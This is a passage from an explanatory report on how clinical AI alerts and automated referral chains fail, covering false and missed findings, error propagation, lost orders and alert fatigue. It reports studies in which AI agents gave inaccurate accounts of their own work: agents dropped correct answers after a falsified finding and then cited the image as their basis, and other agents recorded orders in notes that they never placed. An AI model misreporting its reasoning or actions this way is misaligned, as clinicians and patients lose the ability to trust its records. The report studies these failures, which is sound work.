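Developers can reduce false alerts. An earlier version of the Gustave Roussy software sent 233 alerts, of which 194 were false, and the revision cut the false alerts by about two-thirds. However, Ammari and colleagues tested both versions on nearly the same patients, and several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, Avicenna.AI, so it would be good to repeat the test on new patients. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* (Miao, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) cites other studies of lung-clot software with PPVs from 10% to 83%. That range is too wide for a hospital to rely on a published PPV, so it has to measure its own.

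### When false alerts are manageable

Software that looks for bleeding in the brain has a similar problem. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies and found that commercial products had a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 95.1%. From pooled figures like these, the researchers calculated a PPV for emergency patients in general of about 50% for research models and 61% for commercial products, meaning four or five of every ten alerts would be false.

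Alhasan and colleagues consider this "clinically manageable", because a false alert only brings a scan to the radiologist sooner and does not lead to wrong treatment. They are right about ordinary triage software. In their example of an emergency department with 50 head scans a day, a commercial product would send about two false alerts. The radiologist has to read those two scans anyway, so the main drawback is that they are read ahead of other scans.

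The argument fails if the alert does anything else. Suppose the hospital connects the same software to its ordering system and patient portal, so that each alert requests a neurosurgical consultation and informs the patient. The two false alerts a day would then produce two unnecessary consultation requests and frighten two patients, or more than 700 of each a year. A radiologist may still read the scan within the hour, but the patient will already have read about a possible brain haemorrhage, and somebody will have to cancel the request and explain the mistake. The model is as accurate as before, but the radiologist now reads the scan after the software has acted on it.

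Alhasan and colleagues calculate that more than 85% of alerts would be correct in high-risk groups, where more than a third of patients have a bleed. At that level, they think emergency doctors can reasonably start urgent treatment, including drugs that reverse blood thinners, before the radiologist confirms the finding.

There is a good case for giving the drug on the strength of the alert, because a brain haemorrhage can grow during the wait. But 10 to 15 of every 100 alerts would still be false, and a patient who isn't bleeding could get a drug that raises the risk of a clot. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the hospital saves and how dangerous the drug is, so PPV alone can't settle the question. In this scenario, a doctor can also still check the scan and the patient before giving anything.

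### Missed cases

A single sensitivity figure for stroke software can hide large differences in how well it detects blockages in different parts of an artery. Many severe strokes come from a clot in the middle cerebral artery, and doctors can often remove the clot through a catheter if they act quickly. The artery's main trunk is called M1, and the smaller branches after it are called M2. Li, Zhang and Zong (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery*, cite a multicentre evaluation in which software detected over 87% of M1 blockages but 69.2% of those in M2.

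Other results are much worse. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* (Mellander, Hillal and colleagues, 2023) tested one product on 400 patients in southern Sweden, half of whom had undergone clot removal. The software found 87% of M1 blockages, but only 4 of 30 in the near half of the M2 branches and none of 31 in the far half. It also missed all 20 blockages of one type in the internal carotid artery, which feeds the middle cerebral artery. The manual includes both locations in the product's intended use, and doctors had removed the clot in most of the M2 patients, so these were not trivial findings. An earlier study of the same software had reported that it found 51% of M2 blockages, and the Swedish team could not explain the difference.

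Other manufacturers' products have the same problem. *A multicenter validation and calibration of automated software package* reports a sensitivity of 89.6% for another product, which was also less able to tell blocked from open arteries when the blockage was only in M2. *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* describes a comparison of Aidoc and RapidAI on 50 patients, in which each missed about a quarter of large-vessel blockages. At a hospital that sees many M2 strokes, sensitivity could be considerably lower than advertised.

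A missed case produces no alert, and people may take that as good news. Researchers often support this interpretation with the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition. Alhasan and colleagues put it above 98% for brain haemorrhage in a typical emergency department and argue that hospitals can confidently give unflagged scans lower priority.

In a group of 1,000 patients, 80 would have a bleed at roughly the prevalence implied by the reported PPV figures. A commercial product would flag 72 of the 80 and miss 8. Those 8 are fewer than 1% of the 883 patients left unflagged, but they are a tenth of all patients with a bleed, and they are now in the slow queue. If a radiologist needs ten minutes per scan and reads four flagged scans first, an unflagged patient waits 40 minutes longer. Over a third of the flagged scans show no bleed, so false alerts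 also delay the patients whom the software missed.

Performance also tends to fall in everyday use. Alhasan and colleagues found that the sensitivity of commercial products was about 8% lower in clinical practice than in validation studies. For epidural haemorrhage, a bleed just inside the skull that can need emergency surgery, it was 14% lower.

Sometimes there is no alert because the software never analysed the scan. In the London study, it rejected or failed to process 61 scans, 34 of them for unknown reasons. At Gustave Roussy, the researchers left two patients out of the second analysis because of processing problems, and the totals imply that both had a clot. If we count them as missed, the software found 36 of 39 clots, or 92%. A clinician who sees no alert needs to know whether the software found nothing or did not analyse the scan.

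Even these figures may overstate the software's accuracy, because researchers rarely recheck all the scans that it left unflagged. Ammari and colleagues relied on the original radiology reports for those scans, so a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed would count as a correct negative. Ambrogio and colleagues did have radiologists review a random sample of 106 usable unflagged scans, and the radiologists found three clots. The team then calculated a sensitivity of 96.4% by assuming that every unreviewed scan was clear.

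The 96.4% sensitivity is very unlikely to be right, because the random sample would have to include every clot that the software missed. If three missed clots in 106 scans is typical, the nearly 4,900 unflagged scans would contain about 140, and the true sensitivity would be below 40%. Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true sensitivity could be a good deal higher. The PPV does not have this weakness, because the radiologists checked every alert.

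Radiologists also miss many of these clots. *When Cancer Clots* gives miss rates of up to 50% to 79% for unsuspected lung clots on ordinary CT scans, and describes a single-centre study in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80% to 96% with AI triage. In London, the software flagged 11 clots that the original reports had missed, and the trust took an average of 4.5 days to report a CT scan. Imperfect software can still help patients, as long as radiologists read the unflagged scans as carefully as they did before.

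The risk is a bit different for silent heart conditions. Without the AI-ECG, nobody would have suspected that Samuel's heart was weak, so a missed finding would have left him no worse off than in a hospital without the software. But a breathless patient could be worse off if a negative AI result led the doctor to skip an echocardiogram they would normally have ordered.

### Differences between hospitals, machines and patients

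A hospital that replaces a scanner could see several times as many false alerts, even if the AI stays the same. In the London study, specificity was 99.9% on one Siemens scanner model and 99.4% on another. At the prevalence in that study, the formula gives a PPV of about 94% for the first scanner and 72% for the second.

Moving a model to another hospital can have a larger effect. Li and colleagues describe a comparison of five stroke models in which the sensitivity of two fell to 80% or below on external data.

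AI-ECG models can also lose accuracy when the recording comes from a different type of device. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a test of models trained on hospital ECGs. The test measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it. Performance barely changed at a second hospital, but the AUC for detecting a weak heart fell from 0.88 on hospital ECGs to 0.82 on Apple Watch recordings and 0.75 on recordings from another portable device. Further training on recordings from each device recovered much of the loss.

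Evidence on differences between groups of patients is thin. In the Swedish stroke study, sensitivity was 57% in women and 51% in men, and 60% in people aged 40 to 69 and 51% in those aged 70 or over. Both differences could be due to chance. Ambrogio and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes, but had too few positive cases in several ethnic groups to run a meaningful test. They concluded that the software probably had no significant bias, but their data on ethnicity can't support a conclusion either way.

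El-Medany and colleagues point out a form of unfairness that an overall accuracy test can miss. A model may rank patients equally well within two groups but overestimate the risk in one of them. Suppose some patients in each group have a real risk of 10%, but the model scores those in group A at 20% and those in group B at 10%. If the hospital sends an alert at 15%, only those in group A will get one. Hospitals that use one cut-off for everybody should check for this, particularly if an order follows automatically.

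### What a false alert leads to

The harm from a false alert depends on what it triggers first and how soon a later step reveals the mistake. For Samuel, the first step is an echocardiogram, which is painless and safe. If his heart is normal, he will have lost an afternoon and perhaps some sleep, and the surgeon may have postponed his hernia operation.

A false alert also uses up an echocardiogram appointment that someone with real heart failure might be waiting for. El-Medany and colleagues cite a study of smartwatch ECGs in which the PPV for a weak heart was only about 22%, compared with roughly 40% among those tested in EAGLE. At 22%, nearly four of every five follow-up echocardiograms would show that the alert was wrong.

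A safe test can also lead to riskier ones. Samuel's ultrasound might show that his heart pumps normally but has a slightly unusual valve, and his doctor might order another scan to be sure. Each extra test can produce its own false finding. El-Medany and colleagues conclude that the economic burden of following up false positives from wearable ECGs is probably substantial but largely unmeasured.

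A false finding does more direct harm if it leads to treatment. The usual treatment for a lung clot is a blood thinner, often for months, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. If a doctor starts one because of a false alert and nobody looks at the scan again, later tests may not correct the error, and everyone may assume that the patient feels well because the drug is working.

Wrongly activating a heart-attack team also has serious consequences. Staff prepare the catheter laboratory, sometimes after coming in from home at night. The patient may get strong drugs against clotting and a catheter through an artery before the team discovers that no vessel is blocked, and any other patient who needs the laboratory has to wait. In ARISE, the alert went to cardiologists who could check the ECG themselves. An alert that activated the team directly would need a far higher PPV.

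That is hard to achieve if the software reads every emergency ECG. Suppose 1 in 200 patients is having this type of heart attack and the software has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. The formula gives a PPV of 32%, so about two of every three activations would be false. If staff instead use the software only on ECGs that already worry them, and a third of those patients are having this type of heart attack, the PPV rises to 98%. The real figure would probably be lower because worrying ECGs are harder to tell apart. Software with the same accuracy could therefore cause false activations or prevent them, depending on which ECGs the hospital uses it to read.

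### What people do after a smartwatch notification

Smartwatches notify the wearer directly, so studies of them offer some evidence on what happens when no clinician checks a finding first. Most of these studies are about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke.

The Apple Heart Study followed 419,297 people for a median of about four months. The watch notified 2,161 of them, or 0.52%, of an irregular pulse, and the researchers posted ECG patches to people with notifications, to be worn for up to a week. Of the 450 people who returned a patch with usable data, 34% had atrial fibrillation at some point while wearing it. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* also gives a positive predictive value of 84%, which is the share of notifications arriving during an ECG recording that the ECG confirmed as atrial fibrillation at that moment. Atrial fibrillation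 comes and goes, so a normal patch does not prove that the original notification was wrong. Almost 80% of notified people provided no usable patch, so nobody knows how many of them had the condition.

According to El-Medany and colleagues, more than half of the people who received a notification contacted a healthcare provider, and over a third were advised to have further tests. The notification rate was low, at half a percent, but in a very large population that would still lead to many appointments.

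A study of Huawei watches had better follow-up. *Wearable health monitoring* reports that 424 of about 187,000 users received a notification. Of these, 262 saw a clinician, and 227 (87%) of those had atrial fibrillation. The true PPV would be 54% if none of the other 162 had it, and 92% if all of them did.

Results are much worse with cheaper sensors and lower-risk users. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* covers 86 people in a Michigan study who reported an irregular-rhythm alert, mostly from a home blood-pressure cuff. Only five had atrial fibrillation. Of the 76 people the researchers could assess, about a third reported mild anxiety about the alert and 8% reported moderate anxiety, although the average score was too low to suggest an anxiety disorder.

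A wrong finding can bring people to a clinic. El-Medany and colleagues describe a Mayo Clinic evaluation of patients who came in after an abnormal pulse alert from an Apple Watch. Most had diagnostic tests, but only a minority had a heart problem that called for action. *Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* found that, among children without a rhythm disorder who used the watch recreationally, alerts were the main reason for the visit in 25% of cases. The manufacturer did not design the watch for children.

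False alerts also seem to be associated with lower physical well-being and less confidence in managing symptoms. The alerts may not be the cause, since people who already feel unwell may check their watches more often. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist*, a case report, warns that unsupervised recordings can instead give people a false sense of security.

A hospital message about a scan may well cause more worry than an alert from a watch, because it comes from an institution the patient trusts and may mention a clot or a failing heart instead of an irregular pulse. But a hospital, unlike a watch, can offer a phone number and a quick appointment.

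### More treatment after correct findings

A correct finding can also lead to treatment that does the patient little good. El-Medany and colleagues discuss a computer simulation of screening for atrial fibrillation with wearables in people aged 65 and over. For every 100,000 people screened for a year, the simulation showed about 20 to 23 fewer strokes but 20 to 44 more major bleeds, because more people took blood thinners. It still showed a net gain in healthy life, presumably because strokes tend to do more lasting damage than bleeds. But the benefits and harms were close enough that a higher rate of false diagnoses could matter a lot.

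Small lung clots raise similar doubts. Miao and colleagues describe a 2025 study of more than 13,000 CT scans in which only 10% of patients with AI-detected clots had symptoms. Most of the clots were in smaller arteries, with no sign of strain on the heart. Doctors generally treat such clots in cancer patients, and leaving a real one untreated can be dangerous. But some of these patients may gain nothing from a blood thinner and still risk bleeding. Current software also can't tell a new clot from an old one, which may not need the same treatment. An automatic treatment order wouldn't account for these differences even if every finding were correct.

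The most striking increase in treatment comes from the Yale New Haven health system in Connecticut. *Impact of an Artificial Intelligence-Guided Pulmonary Embolism Response Team (AIPERT)* (Khosla, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for large central lung clots that strain the right side of the heart and alerts a specialist team at the main hospital. A physician there reviews the images, confirms the finding and calls the patient's hospital to discuss a transfer.

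| | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers to the main hospital | 36 | 72 | 75 |
| Clot removals by catheter | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Share of transferred patients who had a removal | 28% | 25% | 37% |

Transfers doubled, and clot removals almost tripled. This might mean that patients in smaller hospitals finally got treatment they needed, or that some had a risky procedure when drugs would have been enough. We can't tell which from the study, because it had no control group and no consistent data on deaths, bleeding or recovery. Khosla and colleagues acknowledge this and say that some patients may have faced extra risk without a measurable benefit.

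It is also unclear how much of the growth came from the AI. The health system added hospitals to the programme during the study, which would have increased transfers anyway. Two joined the AI pipeline in August 2021, in the middle of the paper's "pre-AI" year, and a third joined in June 2022, just as the first AI year began.

The average hospital stay fell from 34 hours to 13, but the first period had only 36 patients, and their stays had a standard deviation of 99 hours. A single patient who stayed for about 25 days could produce that spread and would account for most of the fall.

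The study included only transferred patients with a confirmed clot, so it doesn't show how many alerts the physician dismissed. Yale would need that number before letting the software request transfers without a physician's review.

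## How do errors spread from one automated step to the next?

A correct AI finding can still lead to a wrong referral. The finding passes through several programs on its way to a clinician or a booking desk, and each program uses whatever the previous one sent. A person copying a result between systems might notice that the patient's age looks wrong or that the report is four years old. Software passes such mistakes on unless someone has built in a check for them.

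### A typical error at each step

Most detection errors are false or missed findings, but the software can also find something real and get a detail wrong, such as the side of the body. Recording a right lung nodule as being in the left lung does little harm if the next test is another chest CT, which shows both lungs. But a breast lump found on a chest CT may be followed up with an ultrasound of only one breast. If the order names the wrong side, the ultrasound may look normal, and the patient and doctors may assume the lump was nothing serious.

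A threshold turns a probability into a yes or no. Suppose the cut-off for Samuel's AI-ECG is 30% and his result is 31%. The software marks him "positive", as it would a patient at 95%. If it passes on only that label, later programs can't distinguish between the two patients.

This loss matters most when few alerts are correct. Viz HCM, an AI-ECG sold in the US, looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Its PPV is 13.7%, according to Innolitics, which republishes data from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About six of every seven flags are therefore wrong, mainly because the disease is rare. The FDA file states that the product identifies patients for follow-up and does not replace the normal diagnosis. But a program that receives a "yes" does not receive that caution unless someone has set up the system to send both.

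Software can match a result to the wrong patient. In May 2026, GE HealthCare warned hospitals about an image-processing server on which an application could open the previous patient's exam instead of the one the user had selected, with no error message, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare* (2026). The product is an ordinary image viewer, not AI. The company told users to check the name, ID and date of birth before reading any images. A radiologist can do that easily, but a program that fetches images automatically needs the same check built in.

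Even the right patient's record can be out of date. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported that updates to a patient's medication list in the department's new EHR did not routinely appear at the next appointment (VA OIG, 2024). If Ruth had started a statin last month and the list did not show it, the software would recommend a drug she already takes, which is only a nuisance. Old test results are more dangerous. Suppose Samuel had a normal echocardiogram four years ago. Software that treats that report as current will drop the alert because someone appears to have checked his heart already.

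Software that writes a message or order can record a possible diagnosis as confirmed. For example, Samuel's AI-ECG suggests a weak heart, but this hasn't been confirmed. If the order form's list of diagnoses has no entry for "possible", an agent filling it in may select "heart failure". A language model that shortens a report may also drop the only word that expressed doubt.

Text can also go missing when no step rewrites the report. In August 2025, Change Healthcare recalled a version of its radiology software because reports might not display in full, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Change Healthcare Radiology Solutions Software* (2025). If the missing part is the line that recommends follow-up, the reader may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

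Clinicians can also mistake a flag for a diagnosis. FDA's letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) reminded healthcare providers of the purpose of software that looks for blocked brain arteries. The agency was concerned that they "may not be fully aware" that these tools only prioritize scans, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review*. A message that drops the word "possible" makes this misunderstanding more likely.

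A message can go unread even though the software logs it as delivered, for example when it goes to a doctor who has left the practice and whose inbox nobody opens.

The last step, confirming completion, fails when software counts the wrong event. Suppose Ruth's doctor orders a dedicated heart scan, and Ruth books it but doesn't go. If the tracking software counts the booking as a completed scan, it closes her case and takes her off the list of patients to call. This can do more harm than a lost message, which leaves the case open.

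### Why small error rates add up

Suppose each of the six steps works correctly 98% of the time, and a failure at one step does not make a failure at another more or less likely. The chance that all six work is:

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.886

The other 11.4% of chains contain at least one error. For the whole chain to be right 98% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

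One weak step can make the whole chain unreliable even when the others work well. If five steps are 99% reliable and the sixth is 80% reliable, the whole chain works 76% of the time. Making one of the good steps perfect would raise that only to 77%, whereas improving the weak step to 95% would raise it to 90%. A hospital can't find the weak step unless it measures each step separately, and a vendor's accuracy figure usually covers only the first.

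The one-in-nine figure is the share of chains with an error, and not every error harms a patient. A misspelled street name on a letter may not matter, and a clinician or a later program may catch a more serious mistake.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they usually are not. If each of the six steps is right 98% of the time, the share of chains with an error could be from 2% to 12%. It is 2% if all six steps fail in the same cases, and 12% if no two steps ever fail in the same case. One in nine is therefore close to the worst case, and a chain whose errors cluster would go wrong less often.

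Safety checks catch fewer errors when their misses cluster. Suppose two checks review every referral, and each misses one in ten of the wrong ones. If they miss cases independently, one wrong referral in 100 gets past both. If both rely on the same faulty record, they may miss exactly the same cases. One in ten would then get through, ten times as many as a hospital that assumed independence would expect.

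### How one mistake can look like two pieces of evidence

Checks in these chains often share a source because so much of the information passes through the EHR. Samuel's case could develop like this:

1. The AI-ECG marks him as positive, wrongly.
2. An agent drafts the echocardiogram order and enters "heart failure" as the reason.
3. The EHR adds "heart failure" to his list of diagnoses.
4. Software that sorts cardiology referrals reads both the ECG result and the list of diagnoses, and moves him up the queue because they agree.

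The sorting software's two apparent pieces of evidence both come from one misread tracing. A third program that compares the referral with the record would also find that they match. Even if the echocardiogram then shows a normal heart, Samuel's anaesthetist may read the diagnosis before his hernia operation unless somebody deletes it. Labelling the entry "from AI-ECG, unconfirmed" would prevent much of this if later programs check the label.

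Wrong suggestions can get into patients' notes even when clinicians write the notes. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Sebin, 2026) describes an evaluation at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya where clinicians had advice from a language model. Reviewers judged the advice actively harmful in 115 of 1,469 visits, and in 67 of those 115 the harmful advice appeared in the final documentation.

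In the Kenyan study, reviewers also counted 118 visits in which the clinics fully dealt with a risk that was already present. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and no serious harm that the researchers attributed to the tool. Harmful advice in the notes evidently doesn't always injure the patient. But 14 days is a short time, and in an automated chain another program may act on a false entry months later.

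### Agents that give up a correct answer

An agent might stop an error from spreading if it looked at the scan itself and stuck to what it found. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested this in August 2026 in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*. They gave agents a radiology image with a yes-or-no question, had each agent commit to an answer, then supplied a finding that was the opposite of the truth and asked again.

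The false finding was either the output of an image-analysis tool that the agent could choose to call or a sentence in the conversation attributed to a radiologist. The experiment used 20 questions and four Claude models. The table covers only questions that the agent had first answered correctly.

| Model | Correct at first | Gave up the answer after the tool's finding | Gave up the answer after the "radiologist's" finding |
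|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 16 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 (43%) | 12 (86%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 (20%) | 13 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 (8%) | 10 (77%) |

The tool's false finding misled newer and larger models much less, but all four models changed most of their correct answers when the finding was attributed to a radiologist.

The tool results overstate how careful some of the models were. Sonnet 5 called the tool in only 8 of its 15 cases, so it never saw the false finding in the other seven. It gave up its answer in three of the eight cases where it did call the tool. Opus 5 seems to have mostly ignored the tool, because it gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false. Ignoring the tool protects patients when the finding is wrong but loses useful information when it is right. Opus 5 could have used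 that information, since it answered only 72% of the questions correctly on its own.

The experiment can't show whether agents rely more on radiologists than on software, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge, because the two findings also reached the agent in different ways. An agent may give more weight to text placed directly in the conversation, as it would to a user's request. In a hospital, the agent would probably fetch the radiologist's report through a tool, which the experiment did not test.

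Deferring to a radiologist is not foolish in itself. A real radiologist is usually right, and these agents were wrong on 10% to 28% of the questions when they worked alone. The more serious problem is what the agents wrote after changing their answers. Their explanations almost never mentioned a disagreement, and at least two-thirds in every group cited the image as the basis for the new, wrong answer. (Claude Sonnet 5, one of the four models in the experiment, classified all the explanations, including its own, and no person checked its work.)

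In one case, Opus 5 first noted that both sides of the diaphragm had their normal domed shape, so the lungs were not overinflated. After reading the false finding, it described overinflated lungs and a diaphragm that had lost its dome, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". A doctor who opened that note would think that two readers had examined the image and reached the same conclusion, when both conclusions came from one false sentence.

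This was a small simulation with no clinicians or patients. Roy and colleagues planned to use 251 questions but stopped at 20, all the models came from one company, and the tool was deliberately made to give wrong answers. The percentages could therefore change a lot in a larger study. Telling the agent to verify automated findings against the image cut Haiku 4.5's rate from 83% to 50%, but the samples were too small to show that the instruction works.

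### Agents working through a whole task

A referral involves more than one yes-or-no question. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 longer tasks adapted from real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. Some tasks involved following up incidental findings, as in Ruth's case. The agents worked in a test EHR containing altered copies of real patients' records. They had to find the relevant information, decide what to do, place orders and write a note, which took an average of 27 actions per task.

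The best model, GPT-5.5, fully completed 46% of the tasks, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 32%. Liu and colleagues tested models from spring 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The grading was also strict, and agents usually failed because they left out a required detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan. The two best models rarely reached a plainly wrong conclusion, so the 54% of tasks that GPT-5.5 did not fully complete would not necessarily have ended in harm.

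The results also show why repeating a task is a weak safeguard. Liu and colleagues ran each task three times, and GPT-5.5 succeeded all three times on 28% of tasks and at least once on 57%. If it had an independent 46% chance of success at each attempt, those figures would be about 10% and 84%. The model tended to succeed or fail consistently on a given task, so a second attempt corrected fewer failures than the success rate suggests.

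Across all 12 models, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning, 19% carrying out an action, 18% the written note and 12% finding the information. In many of the failures to carry out an action, for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order.

This may be the most worrying result in the study for a hospital. Samuel's note would list an echocardiogram that the echocardiography lab had no request for, and anyone who checked the note would think the test had been ordered. The researchers caught these failures by looking for the order in the EHR instead of relying on the agent's own account. Hospitals can run the same check automatically and cheaply.

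Many of the faulty notes also resulted from earlier mistakes in the same task. For example, Opus 4.6 wrote that one patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug, although the record listed one. This error could lead a later reader to prescribe the drug twice.

PhysicianBench is also a simulation, although its records come from real patients. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most relied on public benchmarks, simulated settings, old data or small panels of experts. Such studies can show how an agent fails, but not how often its failures harm patients.

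### Notifications and orders that got lost

The clearest real case involves a Philips service for heart monitors that patients wear at home. An algorithm picks out suspicious heart rhythms, and a cardiology technician reviews them and decides which to report to the clinician who ordered the monitoring. According to FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some events recorded between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician. They included ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, and serious forms of heart block, in which electrical signals do not pass through the heart properly. The FDA is aware of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem.

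FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) explains that the algorithm had identified these rhythms, but a later analysis step was switched off. The FDA lists the cause as "use error", while Philips describes a software configuration issue. The fault probably lasted two years because clinicians who heard nothing assumed the patient's rhythm was fine. A daily comparison of events received with events reviewed might have revealed the fault much sooner.

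The correction also depended on a long series of steps. In December 2024, Philips wrote to its 41,282 customers. Clinicians then had to log in to a website and choose from a list of their patients whose recordings Philips should analyse again. If the new analysis revealed an urgent event, it would appear in a summary report on the site, but clinicians would not get the usual urgent notification. Philips left it to clinicians to tell the patients.

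Orders placed by people have disappeared in a similar way. In October 2020, the VA hospital in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new EHR in which clinicians chose each order's destination from a drop-down list. Some destinations on the list did not work for the type of order being placed. If a clinician picked one of these, the EHR accepted the order, displayed it as successful and sent it to an "unknown queue" that the hospital's staff could not see. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue* (2022) reports that more than 11,000 orders had gone to this queue by June 2021.

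The VA's leaders disputed that number. About 77% of the orders were for radiology, and the deputy secretary argued that these should not be counted because they had been filled. The inspector general counted them because staff had to deal with each one. Even without them, the queue received about 2,500 orders for other care, including referrals and ECGs.

Clinical reviewers identified 149 adverse events: 95 minor, 52 moderate and two major. A patient with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment. A homeless patient at risk of suicide never got the psychiatric follow-up a clinician had ordered, and later called a crisis line with a razor in his hand. He survived and was hospitalized.

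None of this involved AI, but automated referrals would be at least as vulnerable, because an AI agent would have received the same false confirmation as the clinicians. The VA's older system was safer in this respect because it rejected orders with invalid destinations and alerted the person placing them.

A radiology technician reported the first missing orders four days after the switch, because patients had asked about scans that nobody had scheduled. Patients can report a missing order only if they know a test is due. Samuel would have heard about an ordinary referral from his surgeon, but he may never hear about one that software places and then loses.

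The closest case to a failed completion check also comes from the VA. EHRIntelligence's *OIG* reports that a system error kept a missed appointment for a patient in Columbus, Ohio, out of the rescheduling queue. The patient died of an accidental overdose about seven weeks later. The inspector general concluded that the error contributed to the overdose, although nobody can know whether another appointment would have prevented it.

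### Few public reports about AI

Public records contain little about problems with AI devices themselves. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched the FDA's adverse-event reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. They found nothing on 826 of the devices, and only ten had a reported communication problem, the category closest to a lost notification. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903. A different count, in Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*, links 60 of 950 devices to recalls.

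FDA's *TPLC* page on triage and notification software for medical images lists 65 clearances, but it is hard to find a public recall of any such product over a notification that failed to arrive. This is weak evidence that the products are safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of 30 injuries and one death across all the AI devices it covered, while the Philips failure alone produced 109 injury reports. It is more likely that many failures go unreported than that AI devices are unusually safe.

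Staff often don't report problems with medical devices because they don't realize a device was involved or don't know how to report it, according to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*. Lost notifications must be especially hard to recognize, because the clinician doesn't know a message was due. If Samuel develops heart failure next year, his doctor probably won't suspect that an AI-ECG flagged him and the alert was lost.

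Existing reports can't provide a failure rate. Sebin and Sebin point out that these reports don't include the number of patients exposed and rarely separate faults in the AI from faults in data transfer or in how people used the AI. To find out how many of its own notifications get lost, a hospital has to follow a sample of AI findings from the original scan or ECG to the completed test.

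## When do clinicians stop responding to alerts?

Alert fatigue is when doctors respond less often to alerts, including true ones, after receiving many that needed no action. A notification can then reach the right doctor and still not help the patient. Most of the research concerns drug warnings and reminders, and it suggests that how long an alert has been in use matters less than how many others arrive with it and how many of those are useless.

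### Too many alerts, or too many useless ones

Two common explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts are overload and learned distrust. A doctor who gets ten alerts during a visit has no time to work out which of them matter, so she misses a useful one. A doctor may also stop reading a certain alert after finding that it is usually wrong or repeats what she already knows. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false drug-allergy alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true ones too. Sending fewer alerts of any kind should help with overload, but reducing distrust requires a larger share of the alerts to be correct.

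*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most detailed test. It used the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York City. A clinician there typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccines, and about 1,000 drug warnings. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

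Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If that pattern held, going from three reminders a visit to six would cut acceptance by about two-thirds. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients a clinician saw.

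Ancker and colleagues count repeated alerts as a form of overload because dismissing them takes effort. But repeated alerts fit the distrust explanation just as well, and the paper itself mentions that people tend to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. The data can't distinguish between overload and distrust as explanations.

The study was also observational, so clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what simple overload would produce. The team cites an earlier review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share overridden. But they also cite a randomized trial of public health messages sent by email, fax or text, in which each additional message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Those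 messages are more like an AI notification in an inbox than pop-up drug warnings are.

Clinicians might also respond less to alerts because they get used to them. Ancker and colleagues looked for this effect in six new reminders. Only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak followed by a drop, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. But in another study they cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

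Clinicians can keep responding to an alert for years, though. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of these warnings in every year from 2020 to 2024. The warning is specific and rare. It appeared 2,361 times in five years, which is fewer than the number of reminders a single clinician in New York saw in one year.

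### What an override rate shows

Researchers usually measure alert fatigue by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following the advice, and it is often high. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

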